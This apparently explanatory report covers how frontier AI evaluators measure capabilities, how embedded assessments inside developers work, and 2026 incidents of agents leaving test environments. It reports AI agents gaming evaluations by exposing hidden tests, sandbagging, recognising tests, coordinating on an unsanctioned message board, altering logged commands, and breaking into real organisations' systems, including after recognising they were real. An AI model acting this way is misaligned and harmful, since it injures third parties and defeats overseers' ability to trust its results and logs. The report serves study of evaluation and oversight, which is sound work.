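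METR tries different scaffolding on a small set of development tasks, fixes any failures unrelated to the model's ability, and then scores the model on a larger, separate set. How hard evaluators should work to draw out the model's abilities depends on the attacker they have in mind. A criminal with little money will use public jailbreaks and ordinary tools, whereas a state might retrain a stolen model.

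Computing budget has the clearest measurements of any part of elicitation. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the evaluator caps how many an agent may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when researchers raised the cap on hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task the best models could complete with 80% reliability rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14. No model finished AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who set the cap at 10 million would have reported no successes for any model.

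Evaluators can remedy this by testing at several budgets and plotting the score against the tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound. But the curve may not level off within the evaluator's budget. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. Extra computing helps much less when an agent gets little feedback on its work. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

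AISI sometimes keeps the token cap low on purpose. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* caps each task at 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models can be compared, and states that this understates what newer models can do. Readers of a score therefore need to know whether the evaluator was comparing models or looking for one model's limit.

### Repeated runs, scoring and human baselines

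An agent may solve a task once and fail the next time, so METR runs each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the resulting 1,000 or so runs would take about a day in theory, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and manual review mean the process typically takes at least one or two weeks.

Evaluators can save some of this effort by repeating only the tasks whose results remain uncertain. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that does this. The paper behind it, *Knowing When to Stop*, describes an evaluation of 200 items with ten attempts at each, or 2,000 trials. The method removed 57% to 97% of these trials. Stopping early is riskiest with weak models, whose rare successes may be the most important result, and the method stops less readily with them.

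Open-ended answers, unlike capture-the-flag exercises, need a rubric written by experts. Evaluators often have another model apply the rubric, after comparing that model's grades with those of human experts. On long tasks, partial credit for completed steps shows how close a failed attempt came to success.

A human baseline lets readers compare a model's score with human performance. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt its tasks, and estimates how long each task takes from the geometric mean of the successful times. Two successful attempts of 4 and 9 hours would give 6 hours, the square root of 4 × 9. METR believes its estimates are probably too long, because these professionals start with less background than someone doing similar work in their own job. Leaving out failed attempts may make the estimates too short. For a harm that involves novices,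 the right comparison is a novice with ordinary internet access, and evaluators must decide how long to give people and how to motivate them.

### Three successes in ten, then six

AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the agent starts without credentials and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

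In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

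It is tempting to conclude that the model's success rate doubled. But ten runs measure a success rate poorly, and a confidence interval shows how poorly. The textbook formula breaks down with so few runs. After ten failures in ten, for instance, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator had proved that the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

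Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the earlier version, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The part before the ± sign is 0.492 and the part after it is 0.343. Dividing their difference and their sum by 1.384 gives an interval of about 11% to 60%. For the newer version, the same calculation gives 31% to 83%.

The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so the two versions could have the same true success rate. But two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. An evaluator can compare the versions directly by calculating how often luck would produce such a gap. The two versions had 9 successes in 20 runs between them. If those nine successes were assigned to the runs at random, the newer version would get six or more about 18% of the time. A gap of three or more in either direction would appear about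 37% of the time, far above the usual 5% threshold.

If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 42 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at that standard. At the same limit of 100 million tokens a run, the two sets could use up to 8.4 billion tokens.

AISI had other grounds for calling the newer version stronger. It completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never completed it. This result makes an improvement more likely, but the results of 3 and 6 on "The Last Ones" don't prove it.

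The Wilson interval assumes independent runs under the same conditions, and it describes the success rate only on this network. AISI's network has no defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. It can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, and more runs on the same network would not settle that.

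### GPT-5.6 Sol and the trouble with time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes at that time.

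To calculate it, METR records how often the model succeeds at tasks of different lengths and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve can take this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

The human time for the task is t, the horizon is h, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 2.5-hour task, so its 50% horizon is 10 hours and its 80% horizon is 2.5 hours.

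The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon is weak evidence of how well a model would do in other fields.

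METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended on what counts as success. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use for scoring. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding.

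| How METR treats cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

To see where the spread comes from, suppose the model attempts a task six times, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly once and cheating three times. Its success rate is 33% if the cheating runs count as failures, 67% if METR discards them and 83% if they count as successes. When this happens on many of the longest tasks, the whole curve shifts.

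Each of the three treatments can bias the estimate. Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits Sol with software work it didn't do, though breaking into a scoring system is a worrying skill in its own right. Discarding the runs may remove the tasks a model finds hardest, since it may cheat most on those. In Sol's case, discarding them left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

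METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Two are far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its current task set unreliable, and the interval around the third extends past that point. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but those scores came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

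### What else can make a score wrong

**Undetected cheating.** AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined tried to cheat on some hacking tasks without being prompted. The Decoder gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 out of 475), 12.6% for Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. The Wilson interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 18%, which includes Sol's rate, so the order of those two may be due to chance.

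Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought often didn't mention it. AISI uses another model to flag suspicious runs and has people read the transcripts of every capability evaluation it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results. But this depends on reviewers recognising cheating, and more capable models may cheat in subtler ways.

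**Leaked test items.** A model trained on the test questions or answers may remember the solutions. Evaluators can search the training data for test items if the developer allows it, or keep the items private, as Scale does with DualChem. When METR runs private tasks on open-source models, it uses only providers that agree to retain no data. Private items don't help much, though, if an agent has internet access and finds a published solution to a similar problem. AISI lists searching the internet for answers as a common cheating method.

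**Models that recognise a test.** METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Evaluators can make the environment more realistic and remove identifying details, but agents are good at finding clues. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the research.

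Reading the chain of thought may reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, but a model could also suspect this without writing it down. METR raises a similar problem with misconduct. Sol's was fairly easy to see, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far less misconduct, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Testing before release can't distinguish a model that behaves better from one that hides its misconduct, and METR says that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

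A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One warning sign is a score well below what earlier measurements during training would predict. The Forum treats such a score as a reason to investigate, while noting that a fault in the test could also cause it. The evaluator can train the model further on similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to hide a skill. This requires more access than many evaluators get. It may also teach the model something new, so a better score afterwards doesn't prove that the model was holding back. AISI has tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, but with any method, an evaluator can rarely know for certain what a model could have done.

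**There are too few long tasks.** As models improve, the result depends increasingly on a few hard tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. It had measured how long people took on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The hacking tasks AISI uses to measure time horizons include six that long. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low token cap, so they can't show how much further its ability extends.

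Evaluators can respond by writing more and harder tasks, and AISI is building networks with active defences, but long tasks take many hours of skilled work to check. Timing three experts on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours if they all finish. New tasks also change the measurement. When METR revised its task set, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks.

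### Why finding nothing proves less

Once reviewers have confirmed that an agent completed "The Last Ones" without cheating, later failures may lower its estimated success rate, but they can't show that it is incapable. A failure is harder to interpret because a capable agent may fail due to poor scaffolding, too little time, a low token budget, sandbagging, a broken task or bad luck. Ten failures in ten attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 28% for the success rate, and that interval accounts only for luck, not for the other causes.

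"Cooling Tower" shows how quickly a negative result can become outdated. When the earlier version of Mythos Preview failed, AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. A month later, AISI reported that the newer version had completed the whole attack.

Evaluators can strengthen a negative result by having a skilled person take the test in the same setup, to check that it is passable, and by raising the budget until the score stops improving. A score far below the danger threshold also leaves more room for error than one just under it. The Forum suggests treating a result as valid for a limited time, because users often find better prompts and tools soon after a release. A negative result is most convincing when it concerns a skill the attack requires, though a mistake about that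 skill would undermine the whole argument.

### What a usable report contains

A reader should be able to tell from the report what the evaluator tested, how hard it tried and what would change its mind. This requires at least:

- the harm, the developer's claim and the threshold, with the date on which the evaluator fixed the threshold;
- the exact model version, which safeguards were off, and whether the evaluator could read the chain of thought;
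- the tasks, why they stand for the harm, and which parts of the path to harm they leave out;
- the scaffolding, tools and token budget, and whether the score was still rising at the limit;
- the number of runs, successes and discarded runs, with an interval for each main result;
- the human baseline, including which times the evaluator measured and which it estimated;
- how the evaluator looked for cheating, leaked answers and awareness of the test, what it found, and how the score changes under other reasonable scoring rules;
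- what it could not check, and who could edit the report.

AISI's first report on GPT-5.5 gave it 2 successes in 10 attempts on "The Last Ones", and its May post gave 3 in 10. Without the version and the details of the runs, a reader can't tell whether the May figure came from a new test, a different version or a correction.

The conclusion should state its limits in or near the sentence that gives the result. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the model a low-risk improvement with respect to two dangers, automated AI research and a model copying itself without permission. It gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes). A comparable conclusion for the earlier Mythos Preview might read: "This version took over an undefended network of about 20 machines in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (95% interval 11% to 60%). It can attack small,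 weakly defended networks once it has access. We did not test it against active defenders."

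## Assessing a developer from inside the company

An evaluator who sends a model tasks through an external interface and studies its responses learns little about the same model's work inside the company, where it may write code, run experiments or help train its successor. The developer's staff decide which systems the model can reach there, and the developer's software monitors what it does. How much harm a misbehaving model could do depends on these tasks, permissions and monitors, none of which the external evaluator can see.

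Apollo Research warns that internal agents may be able to change code, run commands and reach critical infrastructure without robust oversight, and that companies may start using them before anyone has fully assessed them. Controls can also differ within one company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic reports running only some of its internal agents in sandboxes.

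A finished model may also show no sign of problems that were visible during training. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear because the model stops writing down that part of its reasoning. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An outsider with only the released model could not have seen that increase or looked for the training tasks that caused it.

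An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its own offices.

### The pilot at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks red-teaming (deliberately attacking to find weaknesses) a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents.

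METR, the evaluator, found several flaws in Anthropic's agent monitoring that the company had not known about. The monitoring missed some of the agents' activity and did not reliably detect harmful behaviour in the rest. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that a remote evaluator would have missed it. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

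One person working for three weeks on part of a system can show that weaknesses exist, but not how many remain. METR's public account also doesn't mention any test of whether alerts reached a reviewer soon enough to stop an agent.

### Four developers in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

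All four companies answered a detailed METR questionnaire about their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring. METR also tested public models and models the companies shared, including internal ones. Only Anthropic had let an evaluator attack its live monitoring. METR had no comparable check on the other three companies' accounts of their monitoring.

METR concluded that internal agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, but its report does not establish that any had tried. METR separately considered whether such a deployment could survive security and monitoring measures of different strengths. It also found that some companies tracked internal computing use less thoroughly than others, which matters because rogue agents would need computers to run on.

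METR could publish without the developers' approval. But it removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't always tell where METR saw more evidence than it published. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a second round was due to begin within a few months.

### Seven design questions

A permanent arrangement, unlike a pilot, has to choose its terms in advance. Charnock and colleagues, several of whom had already argued for wider outside access, divide these choices into seven categories.

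| Question | Options | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents; their security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three as a minimum |
| Information | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with the access of an employee who does similar work |
| Duration | Fixed; flexible; continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses; periodic; after agreed events; unannounced | Until continuous assessment is feasible, periodic reviews with extra ones after serious events |
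| Terms | Access rights; information security; independence; legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| Disclosure | Nothing; a statement that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | No formal route; a senior safety employee; the board or another oversight body; a government body | A named senior employee, then the oversight body; in time, government for the gravest cases |

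The pilot at Anthropic showed that outsiders can assess monitoring, the first area. Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial of the second, in which evaluators would check whether agents can escape their sandboxes or obtain credentials and computing power their tasks don't require. The third area is alignment, or whether a model's behaviour follows its developer's intentions. Anthropic's experience suggests why a second opinion is useful here. Its automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model it called "Hacker-Opus", even though that model readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

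Evaluators need several sources of information because each one misses something. A live test shows how a safeguard performs, the engineers who run the safeguard know about problems that nobody has written down, and internal records show what the company believed at the time. But staff may hold back in front of outsiders or move a sensitive conversation to a channel the evaluators can't read. Under the paper's proposal, a developer that refuses a request for information has to tell the evaluator why.

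Duration has the largest effect on cost. A fixed period is easy to plan, but nobody knows in advance how long the work will take. METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI grew from two days to six. Findings also go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their models, tools and monitors. Continuous presence has precedents in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and American bank examiners work permanently inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Evaluators who spend years alongside the same people may become reluctant to criticise them, so the paper suggests that members of their organisation who work elsewhere review the findings.

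The case for continuous assessment is strong, but few organisations can supply the staff. For now, most reviews will probably be periodic, and their timing will matter. If developers choose the dates, they may invite evaluators when they expect good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives them time to prepare. Tying reviews to agreed events, such as a major gain in capability or the failure of a safety control, puts them at the right moments, but often only the developer knows that such an event has occurred. Surprise visits are hard to combine with vetting and supervised access.

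Besides the independence rules covered earlier, the terms should give evaluators a way to ask for more access when they find something unexpected. The terms should also include a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and should leave whistleblowing rights intact.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers should not be able to block a review's findings. They discuss an exit clause that would let a developer do so as long as the public learned the review's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but a company could then publish only its good reviews, and readers would have to guess what a missing report meant. They would instead let developers redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

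METR's public account of the Anthropic pilot describes no formal way to escalate a finding that the company declined to address. The paper proposes making one senior employee accountable for the response and sending serious unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Escalation helps only if that body is independent and can compel management to act. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress.

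### Starting from claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, centres on "claim-based, publicly reported assessments". The evaluator takes specific statements that a developer's case for safety depends on, then works out what evidence would test each one.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI examines four claims about subversion, its term for a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. As Mowshowitz quotes them, the claims are that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim supports the others, because finding no subversion is weak evidence if the reasoning behind it would have been undetectable.

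This design makes it easier to decide what access an evaluator needs and gives readers a definite answer, even if that answer is that the evaluator couldn't tell. Its weakness is that evaluators don't test claims nobody thought to make. At OpenAI, Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to look more widely, partly to find dangers nobody had anticipated. The two approaches can work together, with claims giving the public report its structure and continuous access letting evaluators add new claims.

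### Testing a claim about monitoring

Suppose a developer says, "We stop at least 80% of seriously harmful actions by our internal agents before they do damage." An embedded evaluator can test the whole claim by staging 200 safe imitations of harmful actions across the company's internal work. Both figures are invented.

| Part of the claim | Evidence to collect | Evidence against it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
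| Monitors see the action | Staged actions in every type of internal work; the rules that exempt some activity | A type of work that no monitor covers | 190 of 200 seen |
| Monitors flag it | Flags raised on the staged actions, including some that the agent tries to conceal | Frequent misses, especially of concealed actions | 162 of 190 flagged |
| Someone intervenes in time | Review queues, incident logs and response times | Flags that a filter discards or that staff read too late | 140 of 162 stopped |

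The company stopped only 140 of the 200 actions, or 70%. The 95% Wilson interval, 63% to 76%, is entirely below the claimed 80%, so the evidence refutes the claim for actions like these. The monitors flagged 85% of the actions they saw, so publishing only that figure would have made the claim appear supported.

The evaluator should decide before starting which results would support or refute the claim. With 200 staged actions and a 95% interval, stopping 148 or fewer in time would refute the claim, stopping 172 or more would support it, and anything in between would be inconclusive. If one flaw caused many of the failures, the uncertainty would be larger than this interval.

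The evaluator should also check where the ten unseen actions took place. If all ten were in hacking tests, the company would have 95% coverage overall but none in those tests, where it needed coverage most. OpenAI had a similar gap. It had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the hacking evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring requirements.

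Even a supportive result would depend on how well the staged actions imitated those of a model trying to avoid detection, and on whether the monitors continued to have the same information. In a METR study cited by Charnock and colleagues, letting monitors read an agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%, so a claim that holds today could fail if a later model's reasoning became unreadable.

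### Developers' objections

Outside evaluators who work in a developer's office overhear conversations and learn how engineers approach problems, and these trade secrets could be worth a lot to a competitor. Banks and secure government sites have long dealt with similar risks. A bank under inspection by the European Central Bank gives the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems, and the inspection has a defined scope. At US facilities that hold highly classified intelligence, visitors hand over their personal devices, and those without clearance have an escort at all times. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

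AI developers could lend evaluators laptops, log what they open, screen their notes before they leave the building and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. Charnock and colleagues argue that, under strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could be less of a risk in some respects than an employee who can move straight to a rival. That is persuasive for files, but the restrictions can't erase what an evaluator remembers. Screening notes also gives the developer a way to shape the findings, because it decides which notes an evaluator may keep.

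A written account of a company's failures can end up in court. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report its security consultant had written. An assessment agreement can require the evaluator to warn the developer of any legal demand for its findings and to ask the court to keep them confidential, though the court may refuse.

Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, because an assessment that could never uncover wrongdoing would reassure nobody. But while assessments are voluntary, a company that admits evaluators takes on a legal risk that a more secretive competitor avoids. This seems to me the most serious remaining objection. A law that applied to all large developers could fix the problem, but a contract between one developer and one evaluator can't.

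Assessing a developer from inside takes staff time, because engineers have to explain their systems and security staff have to vet and supervise the evaluators. Standard contracts and a single liaison would reduce this work. The findings could also help the developer prepare the summaries of risk from internal use that SB 53 requires it to send to the state, by default every three months. The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. The same few organisations also test models before release, so a team working in one developer's offices has less time for other developers.

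The comparison with banks is limited because bank examiners have legal authority to inspect, whereas AI evaluators need the developer's permission. A developer can easily copy the locked room and the escort, but the evaluator still can't demand to see something the developer withholds.

### What exists by December 2026

Dario Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Anthropic has since appointed Accenture, whose conflict of interest is described above. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. The appointment and planned spending are progress, but neither gives outsiders any findings to read yet.

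OpenAI promised "employee-like access" and signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. 24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the idea came from Anthropic but OpenAI appeared to be the first to act. Whether OpenAI was first depends on what counts as acting, since Anthropic had hosted METR in March and named Accenture in September.

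The four agreements differ a good deal:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It had not given a start date when it announced the pilot. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. A second assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement.
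- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training.

The agreements most clearly fall short of the promise in how they handle conversations with staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This provision is valuable because it makes a refusal visible, but an employee with a serious worry might still hesitate to speak.

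Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The point about standards is fair, but Altman had already set his own by promising employee-like access.

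Other companies have committed to less. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded assessment. Google and Meta took part in METR's risk report and signed the White House accord.

Illinois now requires more than disclosure. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements, so NPR's finding that no law requires outside evaluation was too broad. However, a developer could pass this audit without giving anyone the access METR had at Anthropic.

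## How AI agents got out of test environments in 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested or trained reached computers whose owners were not involved in the work, and in several cases broke into them. These incidents fall into three types. In an escape, the testers meant the environment to be isolated, but the agent broke through the barrier. In an accidental connection, the testers believed the environment was isolated, but it was online, so the agent had no barrier to break through. In an overreach, the testers deliberately connected the environment to the internet, and the agent used the connection for things outside its task. A stronger barrier might have prevented an escape but would not have prevented an overreach.

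### The escape that reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The company wanted to measure the most its models could do so it could decide what safeguards they needed. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model took part in the intrusion, and the research model did most of the damage. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report says the company had trained that model to be highly persistent.

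Persistence was risky because some of the tasks probably had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's many attempts. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

On 8 July, agents began leaving each other notes on the internal server that supplied their software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on this unsanctioned message board by 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, worked from data OpenAI supplied and relied heavily on AI tools to read it.

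OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags they were meant to capture, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the flags in the intended way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they generated, so they may not have needed the attack even to cheat.

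Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, at least three days after Hugging Face had detected the attack, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's security staff to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July they matched credentials from that run to ones stolen from Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

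OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access during training. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to ExploitGym, but they advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the package server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The May and June dates come from OpenAI's own account, which the outside investigators were not asked to confirm.

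Several safeguards that protect OpenAI's products were absent. The filters on hacking requests were off, as evaluators usually switch them off for such tests. The agents also lacked the products' instructions to stay within bounds, no second model reviewed risky actions before the agents took them, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not cover these evaluations. The sandbox blocked direct internet access, but agents that were meant to be isolated from one another shared a package server and, until early July, a single login for it.

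Records of what an agent did may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. An investigator would still want a record that the agent cannot change.

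### Environments that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model broke into a real organisation in six of those runs, which made up three incidents. All involved test environments from Irregular. The prompt stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, and neither company knew that the machines were online.

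The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real company's domain. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

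In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

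In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The earliest of these runs took place in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the incidents. Almost everything known about these cases comes from Anthropic, which said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

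Three more AI developers had similar cases, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) collects on his blog. He quotes OpenAI's statement that the fictional target in one of Irregular's tests had the same name as a real domain, and that the model exploited the real website. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company after what Meta called a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public repository in the other two.

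Google had known about the hacks since July and disclosed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. It said they hadn't warranted disclosure because, by its account, the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

### Did these cases share one cause?

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the testing firm Irregular describes a test scenario in which a model helps a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the target's address inside the simulation, and the vast majority of runs stayed there, but in a handful a model targeted the real domain.

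Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's count of six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, is consistent with that rate, though the two figures cover different sets of runs.

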